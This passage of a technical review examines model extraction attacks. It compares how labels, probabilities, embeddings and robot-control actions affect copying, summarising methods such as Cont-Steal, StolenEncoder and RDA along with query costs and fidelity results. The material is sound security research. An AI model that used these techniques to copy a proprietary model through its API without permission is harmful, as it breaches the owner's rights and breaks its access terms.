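# Model extraction and complex outputs: control policies and multimodal embeddings

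## What it means to copy a model from its outputs

Model extraction, also called model stealing by security researchers, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its outputs without the owner's permission. The copier sends inputs to the model, records the outputs and trains a new model on the pairs, rather than breaking into a server or taking a file. Most of the information available to the copier is therefore in the outputs, which vary a lot between models. Some models return a single word, while others return several thousand numbers or a stream of motor commands.

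A company might sell an image model in three versions, all containing the same encoder, a network that turns a photograph into a list of 512 numbers. The first version adds a small final layer and returns one label, such as "truck". The second returns a probability for each of ten labels, such as 0.81 for truck and 0.15 for car. The third omits the final layer and returns the 512 numbers, called an embedding, which customers use in their own search engines and classifiers. In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) compared these three kinds of output in the laboratory by trying to copy one model through each. Embeddings are also an ordinary commercial product. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Choi and Duerig (2026) announced a Google model that places text, images, video, audio and documents in one shared space. Its embeddings contain 3,072 numbers by default, according to Google Cloud's documentation,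 also titled *Gemini Embedding 2*.

The controller of a robot arm takes in joint angles and a camera image and returns a command for each motor many times a second. Someone copying the controller may never send it a file, because they can buy the arm, run it and record what it does. The controller's inputs also depend on its earlier outputs, since each movement changes what the camera shows next, whereas one photograph sent to the image model has no effect on the following one.

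### One procedure under three names

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual vocabulary, which comes from work on image classifiers. The target model, f, is the one the copier wants to copy. A query is one request, in which the copier sends an input x and receives the answer f(x). The copier gathers many such pairs and trains a second model, the surrogate g, until g(x) is close to f(x). The query budget is the number of requests the copier can make before money or time runs out or the owner cuts off access.

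The measure of closeness depends on the type of output, but training is otherwise ordinary supervised learning. If the target returns probabilities p and the surrogate returns q, training usually minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ log qₖ, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p. For embeddings, the basic method that Sha and colleagues tried minimises the squared difference between the two models' vectors.

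Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) started the field with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, in which they copied models they had placed on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services. Their copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. The services returned precise confidence values with each label, and without those values some kinds of model took up to 100 times as many queries to copy. At the time, Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so one million queries would have cost at least $500.

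*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists what someone needs to copy a model: an endpoint that answers queries, a way to make valid inputs, a budget large enough for the target's complexity, visible outputs, and computing power to train and check the surrogate. If the target controls a robot arm, the first two requirements call for hardware and somewhere to run it.

Developers also copy models for legitimate reasons. In distillation, they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and they routinely do this to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. *ADS-C* (2026) points out that distillation and extraction use the same mechanism, and adds that extraction could expose safety-critical control behaviour as engineers distil more models onto small robots. In practice, the two differ partly in access. According to the Frontier Model Forum's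 *Issue Brief* (2026), a company distilling its own model may train the student on the teacher's inner activations, while an outsider often has only the outputs. Oliynyk and colleagues note that distillation methods carry over to extraction when the student needs only the teacher's answers and trains after the teacher is finished.

The other difference is permission, which has become a political dispute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate and widely used method, but accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory. China's commerce ministry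 replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. None of these parties disputes how distillation works or that it has legitimate uses.

For controllers, the corresponding technique is imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations instead of from a score. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised training on recorded states and actions. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, argued that copying a controller is equivalent to imitation learning, with the target as the expert. Their copier could run the target in its normal environment and watch, but it could not set the states, whereas a cooperative expert might demonstrate whatever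 the learner asks for. It also saw the chosen actions without confidence scores.

### What a query can return

The poorest answer is a label. A choice among ten classes carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information.

Probabilities also show how the model ranks the labels it did not choose. For example, the copier can learn from a photograph's score of 0.15 for car that the model places it nearer to the cars than to the frogs. Distillation often increases the smaller probabilities by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. With T = 2, the probabilities 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04 become roughly 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13, which gives the lower-ranked labels more influence on training. Some services return only the few highest scores. Others add a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the answer, which Oliynyk and colleagues treat as a separate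 type of output.

Logits are the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. A function called softmax does this by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the logits 2, 1, 0 and the logits 5, 4, 3 both give 0.67, 0.24, 0.09. A copier can tell these two cases apart from the logits but not from the probabilities.

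An embedding is longer than a classifier's output and has no fixed list of classes. A vector of 3,072 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 98,304 bits, although much of that may be redundant or too fine to help someone copy the model. No single coordinate need mean anything. Customers pay for the arrangement of the vectors, in which similar inputs are close together.

Actions are harder to place in the order. A game-playing model that presses one of four buttons returns at most two bits, less than a label in the ten-class example, while a model controlling a seven-joint arm may return seven real numbers. Actions differ from other outputs in their structure, because how good an action is depends on what happens afterwards. Some controllers return a sequence at once, such as the next fifty positions of a gripper, and each element then has to fit with its neighbours as well as with the input.

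Text is also a sequence, and the most open-ended of these outputs. A language model generates each word or word fragment based on the ones before it, and a long answer may include the reasoning as well as the result, which is valuable to someone copying the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation that sought reasoning that the company withholds from its final answers.

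### Encoders and policies

Encoders like those in the study by Sha and colleagues learn without labels, through contrastive learning. The training program makes two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring it. It then adjusts the network so that the two versions get nearby embeddings and versions of different images get distant ones. For versions a and b of one image, a typical loss is −log [exp(sim(a,b)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(a,c)/τ)]. Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, the sum runs over b and the other images in the batch, and the constant τ sets how much weight the other images most similar to a get. The loss falls as b's term makes up a larger share of the sum. After training on enough images, the network gives trucks embeddings near those of other trucks, even though no image was labelled as a truck. This training takes a lot of computation.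 Sha and colleagues cite an encoder, SimCLR, that was trained on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores with batches of 4,096 images. A multimodal encoder can learn the same way from pairs of different kinds of data, such as a photograph and its caption, which produces an embedding space that images and text share.

A policy is the function inside a controller that takes in the system's current state (such as joint angles, speeds and the position of a block) and returns an action at each step. The action moves the system into a new state, partly by chance, and yields a reward, a number the designer has attached to good and bad outcomes, such as +1 when the arm sets the block on a stack. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the total reward per episode, which is one run from start to finish. It usually applies a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward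 t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37%. Someone who clones the policy from recordings can ignore the reward, but the surrogate will still have to act in states produced by its own earlier actions, including its errors.

### Three standards for a good copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals. Task accuracy means that the surrogate is right about as often as the target. Fidelity means that it gives the same answers as the target, including the wrong ones. Functional equivalence is much stricter and requires the same answer on every possible input, even noise that no customer would send.

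Suppose a target names 90 of 100 bird photographs correctly. Surrogate A also gets 90 right, but its ten errors fall on different photographs, so the two models disagree on 20 photographs and A's fidelity is 80%. Surrogate B repeats the target's ten mistakes, including the wrong names, and scores 90% for accuracy and 100% for fidelity. Surrogate C gets all 100 right, but its fidelity is only 90% because it disagrees with the target on the ten photographs the target got wrong. Anyone who wants a free bird app would be satisfied with A but prefer C. B would be more useful for rehearsing attacks on the target, because photographs that fool B are more likely to fool the target too.

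Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tried 180 attack set-ups on each of three image classifiers and found that surrogates reproduce a target's correct labels much better than its incorrect ones. An accurate target is therefore easier to copy faithfully. Randomness in training also limits fidelity, because two training runs that start from different random numbers end in slightly different models. Jagielski and colleagues gave a copier the target's exact training data, a set of small clothing images, and fidelity still reached only 93.4% on test images and 60.2% on random noise.

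Functional equivalence requires other methods. Jagielski and colleagues achieved it for networks with one hidden layer by solving for the weights directly, using logits at very high precision. They also proved that it is infeasible for some networks. A network can return zero everywhere except in one tiny region, which the copier has to find by search. If the hidden layer is 3k units wide and each input feature can take p values, the search needs on the order of pᵏ queries. With 8-bit pixels and k = 4, that is about 4.3 billion.

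The three goals have to be redefined for richer outputs. Chen and colleagues define accuracy for a policy as a small gap in expected total reward, and fidelity as a small distance between the two policies' actions. A simpler measure of the reward gap is the return ratio, which is the surrogate's average total reward divided by the target's. Two robot arms may stack blocks equally well while one reaches from the left and the other from the right, so their return ratio is 1 but their fidelity is poor. Embeddings have no correct answer to score against, and comparing their numbers directly can mislead. If a surrogate's vectors were the target's vectors rotated, the distances between them would be the same and a search engine built on them would work just as well, but almost none of the numbers would match. Sha and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on top of each encoder and compared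 the labels.

### The disagreement

Papers differ on whether a larger or more structured output space makes a model harder or easier to copy well. Chen and colleagues give reasons to expect it to be harder, at least for policies, because the copier sees actions without scores and isolated pairs of state and action don't show how decisions relate over time. Sha and colleagues found the reverse for image encoders, which they copied more successfully than the classifiers built on them, and they credit the richer information in each embedding. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) places the main difficulty in obtaining suitable inputs, since in its experiments with classifiers a copier's success depended mostly on already having data like the target's training data.

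## The case that complex outputs make copying harder

Chen and colleagues gave four reasons why methods for copying classifiers should fail on policies trained by reinforcement learning. Two are the missing scores and the loss of timing in separate state-action pairs. A third is that policies have deeper and more complicated networks than the small models that some earlier attacks could copy. The fourth is that policies behave more randomly than classifiers, and their behaviour depends heavily on the environment. They concluded that a copier needs different methods, and built one that worked.

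### What the four reasons concern

Depth is a property of the network rather than of its output. Image classifiers can be deeper than many game-playing policies. In the game where Chen and colleagues tested their copies, most of the target policies had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and the rest had one, so their experiments can't show whether depth makes a policy harder to copy.

Whether a copier sees a model's scores depends on the access its owner gives. A policy that chooses among game buttons computes a score for each button, much as a classifier does for each label, and the owner of either model can hide the scores. Someone copying a classifier that returns only labels has no scores to work with either.

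Dependence between steps comes mainly from the environment. Many policies choose an action from the current state alone, so one recorded state-action pair is as complete a sample of the policy as a labelled photograph is of an image classifier. The order of events still determines which states the copier sees and what happens to the surrogate after it makes a mistake. If a policy has memory, its action also depends on earlier inputs, so the copier has to record whole histories.

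The randomness comes partly from the target's output. Suppose that in some state the target pushes left 70% of the time. A single answer shows only "left" or "right", and even 100 answers for that state would leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way in the estimated probability. If the copier can't set the state and the system has continuous positions and speeds, the copier may never see exactly the same state twice. The surrogate then has to learn the probabilities by pooling answers from similar states.

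The randomness in large robot models is harder for a copier to handle. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes models that draw a random noise vector z and convert it, together with the observation o, into a short sequence of actions, a = F(z; o). The copier sees o and a but not z. If a cup stands in the arm's way, the target might pass it on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A surrogate trained to minimise squared error would learn the average of the two paths, which runs into the cup. The structure of the output does make copying harder here, and a method that works for labels would fail. But a surrogate that also starts from noise can learn both routes, so the copier needs a better-suited model and enough examples, but no extra access to the target.

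### From extraction to imitation

Chen and colleagues' formal definition of extraction requires the surrogate to be close to the target in both reward and actions. For any sequence of states s₁ to s_T, the gap in expected total reward, |E[Σ r(sᵢ, aᵢ*)] − E[Σ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)]|, must be at most δ, where aᵢ* is the target's action in state sᵢ and aᵢ is the surrogate's. The expected distance between the two action distributions must be at most ξ.

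They then prove that a copier with a good enough imitation-learning algorithm can meet both limits. To meet the fidelity limit, they assume that the algorithm keeps the action distance below some ε on every sequence of states. For accuracy, they assume that less than δ of reward depends on the actions on which the two policies differ. The printed theorem requires ξ ≤ ε, but the proof needs ξ ≥ ε. The experiments set the two equal, so the error doesn't affect them.

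The proof has other limits. Its copier picks states at random and feeds them to the target, which the study's description of the attacker rules out. The definition also compares both policies on the same states. In Cart-Pole, a simulated game in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, each step survived earns one point. If the surrogate differs from the target on three of 200 fixed states, the theorem counts a loss of at most three points. In an actual game, one wrong push can drop the pole and lose every point that would have followed. The theorem shows that extraction is no harder than imitation when imitation already works everywhere. It doesn't show how well imitation works, which is the question that matters for policies.

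The last assumption is that the copier and the target's owner search the same hypothesis class, or set of possible policies. Chen and colleagues took this to mean that the copier must use the target's training algorithm. This is stronger than the theorem requires, since two algorithms can train the same network and so search the same set of policies. Their reading still shaped the attack, which begins by working out how the owner trained the target.

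### Guessing the training algorithm

Chen and colleagues chose five common reinforcement-learning algorithms: DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR. DQN estimates the value of each possible action and picks the one with the highest value. The study groups the other four as algorithms that train a policy together with a second network that evaluates its actions. For each of two games, Cart-Pole and Atari Pong, the researchers trained 50 models with each algorithm and kept only models that played well. The 250 "shadow" models for each game stood in for targets whose algorithm the copier doesn't know. Each model supplied 50 action sequences, for a total of 12,500 per game, and a recurrent neural network learned to identify the algorithm from the actions alone.

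In Cart-Pole, the classifier averaged 82.4% accuracy, against 20% for guessing, with results ranging from 54% for ACER to 99% for PPO. A random forest, which handles sequences poorly, reached only 44.6%. So timing carries information, as Chen and colleagues had argued, and a copier can use it.

Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random into training and test sets, so sequences from one shadow model could have ended up in both. The network might then have learned to recognise individual models. This is less of a concern because average accuracy was still between 71.6% and 80% when they trained new targets with different learning rates, longer training or an extra layer.

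The algorithm was easier to identify in Pong, which has six actions, than in Cart-Pole, which has two. Chen and colleagues attributed this to larger action spaces revealing more about the model. A sequence of 200 choices between two actions carries at most 200 bits, while 200 choices among six carry up to 517. This is evidence against the view that complex outputs protect a model, at least for this part of the attack, but it comes from only two games, which differ in much besides the number of actions.

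### The imitation step

To copy the policy itself, Chen and colleagues used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks against each other. The surrogate plays the game, and the discriminator estimates whether sequences of states and actions came from the surrogate or the target. Training improves the discriminator's estimates while making the surrogate's sequences harder to distinguish from the target's. Unlike behaviour cloning, this method trains the surrogate in states that its own actions produce, so the copier needs a working environment. Chen and colleagues repeated the process until a surrogate's reward matched the target's, so the copier must also be able to measure reward.

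They reported imitation results only for Cart-Pole. When both target and surrogate used PPO, the surrogate earned less reward than the target after the first round and matched it after the second. To measure fidelity, they sampled 100 actions from each model in the same states and compared the distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states, which indicates high fidelity. A model trained with the same algorithm but without imitation behaved much less like the target.

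Surrogates performed poorly when the copier assumed the wrong training algorithm. When the target was trained with ACER and the copier used PPO, the surrogate never reached the target's reward, and mismatched surrogates of PPO and DQN targets rarely scored well. This is the study's best experimental support for the claim that policies are harder to copy, because a copier who didn't know the target's algorithm would have failed. But the obstacle is not knowing the training method, and the first stage of the attack usually identified it.

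The study doesn't test a classifier-copying method or plain behaviour cloning on the same targets. The claim that such methods fail on policies rests on the four arguments, while the experiment shows that another method succeeds on a game with two actions. Chen and colleagues expected their attack to extend to robot navigation and motion control but didn't try it there.

The effort required is a better argument that complex outputs make copying harder. The imitation step reportedly takes about as much effort as training a new model from scratch, and the copier must first train the shadow models, although these can be reused for many targets. Someone who has the environment and can measure reward could train an independent policy instead. Imitation reproduces the target's particular behaviour, which matters most for planning an attack on it.

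### Two other studies of small controllers

Behzadan and Hsu (2019) had already copied policies for that purpose in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, a year before Chen and colleagues presented their attack as the first. They also used Cart-Pole, with targets trained by DQN, A2C and PPO2, a version of PPO. Their attacker observed 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of play, including the reward at each step, and had a replica of the environment. The attacker used the same method for all three targets, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which trains first on the recorded steps and then by trial and error.

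After 100,000 training steps, the surrogates had not converged on an optimal policy, but they were good enough to guide attacks. Behzadan and Hsu used each one to train a second policy that decided when to falsify the target's observations. In episodes of up to 500 steps, falsifying an average of 6 to 11 observations left the targets 478 to 491 points short of the maximum.

Another test required a closer match. Behzadan and Hsu looked for tiny changes to a state that would alter the surrogate's action, and counted how often the same change also altered the target's action. The table gives the average number of successes per 500-step episode.

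| Target's algorithm | 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DQN | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
| PPO2 | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

A thousand observations were enough to build a damaging attack, but far more of the small changes carried over after 5,000. The copier's method belongs to the same family as DQN, yet the DQN target gave the worst result at 1,000 observations and was barely ahead of PPO2 at 5,000, so matching the algorithm brought no clear benefit here. This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, because Behzadan and Hsu measured the success of attacks and didn't require the surrogate to play as well as the target. But it suggests that whether a copier needs to match the target's algorithm depends on the copier's goal.

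In *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023) set a harder goal for copying the controllers of physical systems. They wanted a surrogate whose action stays within a chosen distance ψ of the target's in every possible state. Their copier watches a system with random behaviour and can't choose which states come up. They point out that observations alone can't guarantee this closeness, because the target could do anything in states nobody has seen. The same limit applies to classifiers, as Jagielski and colleagues showed with networks that return zero almost everywhere.

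Sajid and colleagues used knowledge of the reward to fill the gap. Their copier can estimate, with bounded error, the total reward that any set of network weights would earn. Reinforcement learning pushes the weights towards a peak in total reward, where the slope is zero. Before watching the target, the copier samples many sets of weights, estimates the slope at each and fits a smooth function to the estimates. A constraint solver then lists sets of weights where the slope could be zero, keeping them a minimum distance apart, until it finds no more. If the assumptions hold, at least one policy on the list is within ψ of the target in every state. The copier then watches the target and removes every candidate whose action differs from the target's by more than ψ in an observed state.

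For a pendulum controller, with a reward that penalises tilt, speed and effort, the first phase produced 2,047 candidates. Over 25 runs, 150 observations cut these to between 1 and 13, with an average of 4.24. The second task was to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, where the reward is sparse and the function has many peaks. The first phase produced 9,136 candidates for this task, and 150 observations left an average of 6.13. In one of these runs, three candidates survived. All three agreed with the target throughout the recording, but one broke the error limit elsewhere in the state space. A recording of good behaviour can fit several policies that differ in situations it doesn't cover, which supports the view that policies are hard to copy across the whole state space.

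The controllers were tiny, and the method would be very hard to scale to larger ones. In the paper's notation, the pendulum network has 11 parameters, so a grid with only two values for each has 2,048 points. A Cart-Pole network like those that Chen and colleagues copied has about 4,600 parameters, and the same grid would have 2⁴⁶⁰⁰ points. The guarantee also assumes that training ended exactly at a peak, but engineers often stop earlier. The controller's output was a single number in both tasks, so neither the difficulty nor the success came from a complex output.

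### Robot foundation models

The view matters most for the newest robot controllers, which should be hard to copy if complex outputs protect a model. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and returns motor commands. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models in which each action consists of seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. A sequence of 50 such actions contains 350 numbers.

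As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tried to extract such a model through queries. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on large pretrained models. Its categories include tampering with the model, malicious instructions, altered scenes and attempts to learn whether a recording was in the training data, but not model extraction. For reinforcement learning generally, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes work on extraction as limited.

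Copiers could plausibly get access to these models, so a lack of access doesn't explain the lack of studies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a printed patch that steers a robot towards an action the attacker chooses. In one version, the attacker can send observations and instructions to the model and see only the predicted actions, which is the access a copier would need. Liu and colleagues likewise describe robot models that partners run through an interface while the owner keeps the weights private. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) extends protection to the training data, proposing changes to robot demonstrations that hinder unauthorised training on them.

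Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, argued that copying large robot or driving policies may not be worthwhile. Owners train these models on huge private datasets, sometimes from several kinds of robot. A copier with one or a few robots would struggle to gather comparable data, and an online service may impose rate limits or high charges. They add that distillation often loses performance, though they accept that it might still work under the right conditions. They tested neither point. Their main argument is about the range of situations a copier can record, so it would apply just as well if the robot returned one number instead of seven.

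Research on permitted distillation gives some idea of how many queries copying a control policy might take. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) describes an earlier method, RPD, that trains a student by querying a vision-language-action teacher at every step. At ten steps a second, an hour of practice would take 36,000 queries, which rate limits could easily prevent. *SynthDemo-RL* itself has the teacher generate demonstrations once, and the student then trains without it.

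Copying doesn't always reduce performance. In *What Can a VLA Learn from the Agent That Calls It?* (2026), a language-model agent directed a navigation model and raised its success rate from 38% to 53% on 100 test episodes. After training on 63 of the agent's sessions, the navigation model reached 57% on its own. It entered the goal area less often than the agent did, but was better at stopping there. Its lead over the agent is only four episodes and could be chance. It was also already a capable navigator, and the agent had been using it, whereas an outsider with an untrained model would start with much less ability.

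Liu and colleagues came closest to an extraction experiment when they tested whether their watermark would pass to a student model. For one of their two models, π0.5, they took existing robot demonstrations, replaced the recorded actions with the teacher's and trained a small add-on to a model for 1,500 steps. A copier would follow much the same procedure, but would first have to find suitable recordings. Liu and colleagues treat this kind of copying as an extreme case of what a thief might attempt, because it requires data and computing and may yield a weaker policy. They didn't measure how many queries an outsider would need.

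An experiment that did so would also need a carefully chosen measure of success. Sun and colleagues, who were concerned with the reuse of released weights, observe that different vision-language-action models can behave very similarly when they succeed at the same task. A surrogate's success rate alone wouldn't distinguish it from an independently trained model.

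## The case that rich outputs make copying easier

Nobody appears to have extracted a large robot model through queries, but several groups have extracted encoders, and their results suggest that a long output helps the copier. A copier who gets the label "truck" from a ten-class classifier learns only that truck scored higher than the other nine classes, whereas an encoder might return 512 numbers for the same photograph, and training can correct the surrogate's error in each one. For this reason, *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that encoders would be easier to copy than models that return labels or scores.

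### One target, three outputs

Sha and colleagues tested the idea by copying the same target models using their labels, probabilities or embeddings. They trained four small encoders on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, using a different contrastive method for each. They added a final layer to each encoder to produce the labels and probabilities.

The copier's images came from CIFAR10 itself or from one of three other sets: STL10 (photographs of similar objects), SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes). The researchers measured fidelity on CIFAR10's test images. For the encoder trained with SimCLR, the results were:

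| Output the copier received | CIFAR10 images | STL10 images | SVHN images | Fashion-MNIST images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Probabilities | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Embeddings | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

With the target's own training images, embeddings scored modestly higher than labels, 0.785 against 0.712. With house numbers, embeddings scored 0.507 and labels 0.192, while random guessing would score about 0.1. The other three encoders showed much the same pattern.

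A likely reason is that the classifier has to assign every house number to one of its ten classes, such as truck or frog, so the labels give the copier little information about how the classifier recognises trucks. The embedding of a house number still describes its edges, colours and shapes. Probabilities were barely better than labels, although they contain more information. The classifier computes them from the embedding, but its final layer keeps only what helps to separate the ten classes.

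The comparison favours embeddings in one respect. To turn a copied encoder into a classifier, Sha and colleagues trained a final layer on labelled images from the downstream task, the job a customer wants the encoder for. That task was CIFAR10 in this experiment, so even an attacker who had queried only with images of house numbers got labelled CIFAR10 images to train the final layer. The study describes no such step for surrogates trained on labels or probabilities, and scores as low as 0.17 suggest there was none. The extra training can't explain all of the difference, because one surrogate encoder that received it reached a fidelity of only 0.178 after being trained with an unsuitable loss. A fairer test would give every attacker the same labelled images.

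### Learning from relations between images

The surrogates in the table learned from embeddings in the simplest way, by minimising Σ‖tₖ − sₖ‖², the sum of the squared distances between the target's vector tₖ and the surrogate's vector sₖ for each image k. Each image contributes separately, so a truck vector misplaced by a given distance adds the same amount to the loss whether it has moved towards the cars or away from them.

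Sha and colleagues then built a contrastive attack, Cont-Steal, that takes the other images into account. The copier makes two altered versions of each image and sends one to the target and the other to the surrogate. For image i, the loss is

ℓ(i) = −log [ exp(sim(sᵢ,tᵢ)/τ) / ( Σₖ exp(sim(sᵢ,tₖ)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(sᵢ,sₖ)/τ) ) ]

where sim is again the cosine and τ the weighting constant. The first sum covers the target's vectors for every image in the batch, and the second covers the surrogate's vectors for the other images. The formula closely resembles the loss that trains an encoder in the first place, but here a finished model supplies some of the vectors.

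Suppose a batch contains a truck, a car and a frog, all vectors have length one, and τ is 0.5. Surrogates A and B each produce a truck vector with a cosine of 0.8 to the target's truck vector. The squared distance is 0.4 for both, so the simple method scores them equally. However, A's truck vector has a cosine of 0.7 to the target's car vector, while B's has a cosine of 0.3. The remaining cosines are the same for both: 0.1 to the target's frog, 0.5 to the surrogate's own car and 0.1 to its own frog. The contrastive loss is then −log(4.95/14.17) = 1.05 for A and −log(4.95/11.94) = 0.88 for B. Training therefore favours B, which is less likely to confuse trucks with cars.

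In one test, the copier used STL10 images to copy the SimCLR encoder, and the downstream task was also STL10. The copy's accuracy rose from 0.457 with squared error to 0.714 with the contrastive loss, close to the target's accuracy of about 0.73. In the CIFAR10 experiment, the contrastive loss raised fidelity from 0.50 to 0.83 with STL10 images and from 0.51 to 0.70 with house numbers. Sha and colleagues attribute the gain to the other vectors acting as anchors that help fix each new vector's position. For another encoder, fidelity fell from 0.817 to 0.314 when they dropped one of the two sums from the loss. They identify the dropped sum as the one over the surrogate's own vectors in their text, but as the other sum in their table.

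It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from relations between images, because Cont-Steal also trains on altered images and the squared-error method doesn't. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) also uses altered images, but compares each surrogate vector only with the target's vector for the same image. When Sha and colleagues compared the three methods with STL10 images, fidelity was 0.499 for squared error, 0.766 for StolenEncoder and 0.829 for Cont-Steal. StolenEncoder therefore achieved about four-fifths of Cont-Steal's gain over squared error without using relations between images.

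Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, tried several losses within a single attack. Averaged over seven downstream tasks, squared error gave an accuracy of 61.0%, cosine similarity 72.5%, and a contrastive loss adapted from Cont-Steal 72.2%. Cosine similarity did as well as the contrastive loss even though it compares each vector only with its counterpart. Liu and colleagues found the reverse on one encoder, where cosine similarity gave 59.1% and ordinary distance 74.6%. There seems to be no single best loss for copying an encoder, and the choice of loss can matter as much as the richness of the output.

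The results were especially poor when Liu and colleagues treated an embedding as a set of class scores. They applied softmax to both models' vectors and minimised the cross-entropy, as in ordinary distillation. On a task with 43 kinds of traffic sign, the surrogate's accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 79.4% for StolenEncoder. They concluded that a loss made for classifiers doesn't suit encoders. Their set-up may also have contributed to the failure, because Wu and colleagues used a closely related loss and scored 57.0% on the same signs, where their target scored 61.8%.

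Matching the vectors one by one could be worse than making no queries. With 2,500 images, this method gave Liu and colleagues 51.5% on the traffic signs, while a new encoder trained on the same images without consulting the target scored 71.4%. StolenEncoder reached 79.2% and the target 80.7%. These figures support part of Chen and colleagues' argument about policies, since a copier who keeps the old method when the output changes may do badly. However, copying with StolenEncoder added only about eight points to what the copier could achieve alone.

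### What the queries cost

Training on altered images can require many queries. Sha and colleagues estimated that copying their SimCLR encoder cost $11.83, compared with $58.68 to train it from scratch. That estimate includes $10 for queries, enough for 10,000 at $1 per 1,000. But in their published algorithm, the copier alters the images again on every pass through the data and sends the new versions to the target. A hundred passes over 10,000 images would take a million queries and cost $1,000 at the same price, far more than training the encoder. The copier would have to reuse the target's earlier outputs to keep the cost near $11.83.

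In StolenEncoder, the copier queries the target once for each original image, stores the returned vector, and trains the surrogate to return that vector for the original and for any altered version. This works because contrastive training has taught the target to give similar vectors to different versions of one image. In a test with 100 passes, reusing the vectors cut the number of queries from 252,500 to 2,500 without reducing accuracy.

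Wu and colleagues argued that a single vector can be a misleading training goal. When an image is unlike the target's training data, the vectors for its altered versions can scatter, and some end up nearer to the vectors of other images. Their attack, RDA, sends the target about ten versions of each image, averages the resulting vectors and trains the surrogate towards that average with no further queries. They compared RDA with the earlier methods on a CIFAR10 encoder, giving each method the same 2,500 images. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy as a percentage of the target's.

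| Method | Queries | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squared error | 2,500 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 64.0 |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 98.8 | 68.8 | 82.1 |
| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | 98.0 | 73.9 | 88.5 |
| RDA, one query per image | 2,500 | 99.0 | 77.5 | 89.8 |
| RDA, ten queries per image | 25,000 | 99.3 | 83.1 | 93.7 |

RDA did slightly better than Cont-Steal with 1% of the queries. All five copying methods received answers of the same length, so the differences in their results come from how they used those answers.

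Dziedzic and colleagues copied two image encoders, each with less than a fifth as many queries as the target had training images. For an encoder trained on 50,000 CIFAR10 images, 9,000 queries produced a surrogate that scored 76.9% on CIFAR10, compared with the target's 79.0%. For an encoder trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet images, 200,000 queries produced a surrogate that scored 90.5% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with the target's 91.9%.

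The ratio was lower still for text. In *Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) needed as few as one query for every 40 of the target's training examples. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) still cites the study as evidence that sentence encoders are easy to copy. But Dziedzic and colleagues knew the target's architecture and training data, so they could start from the same kind of language model as the owner and query the target with text from the same datasets. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, consider that knowledge unrealistic for a commercial service.

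These ratios show that copying an encoder can take much less data than training one. They don't show whether embeddings are better than labels, because they compare copying with training.

### Larger targets and stricter tests

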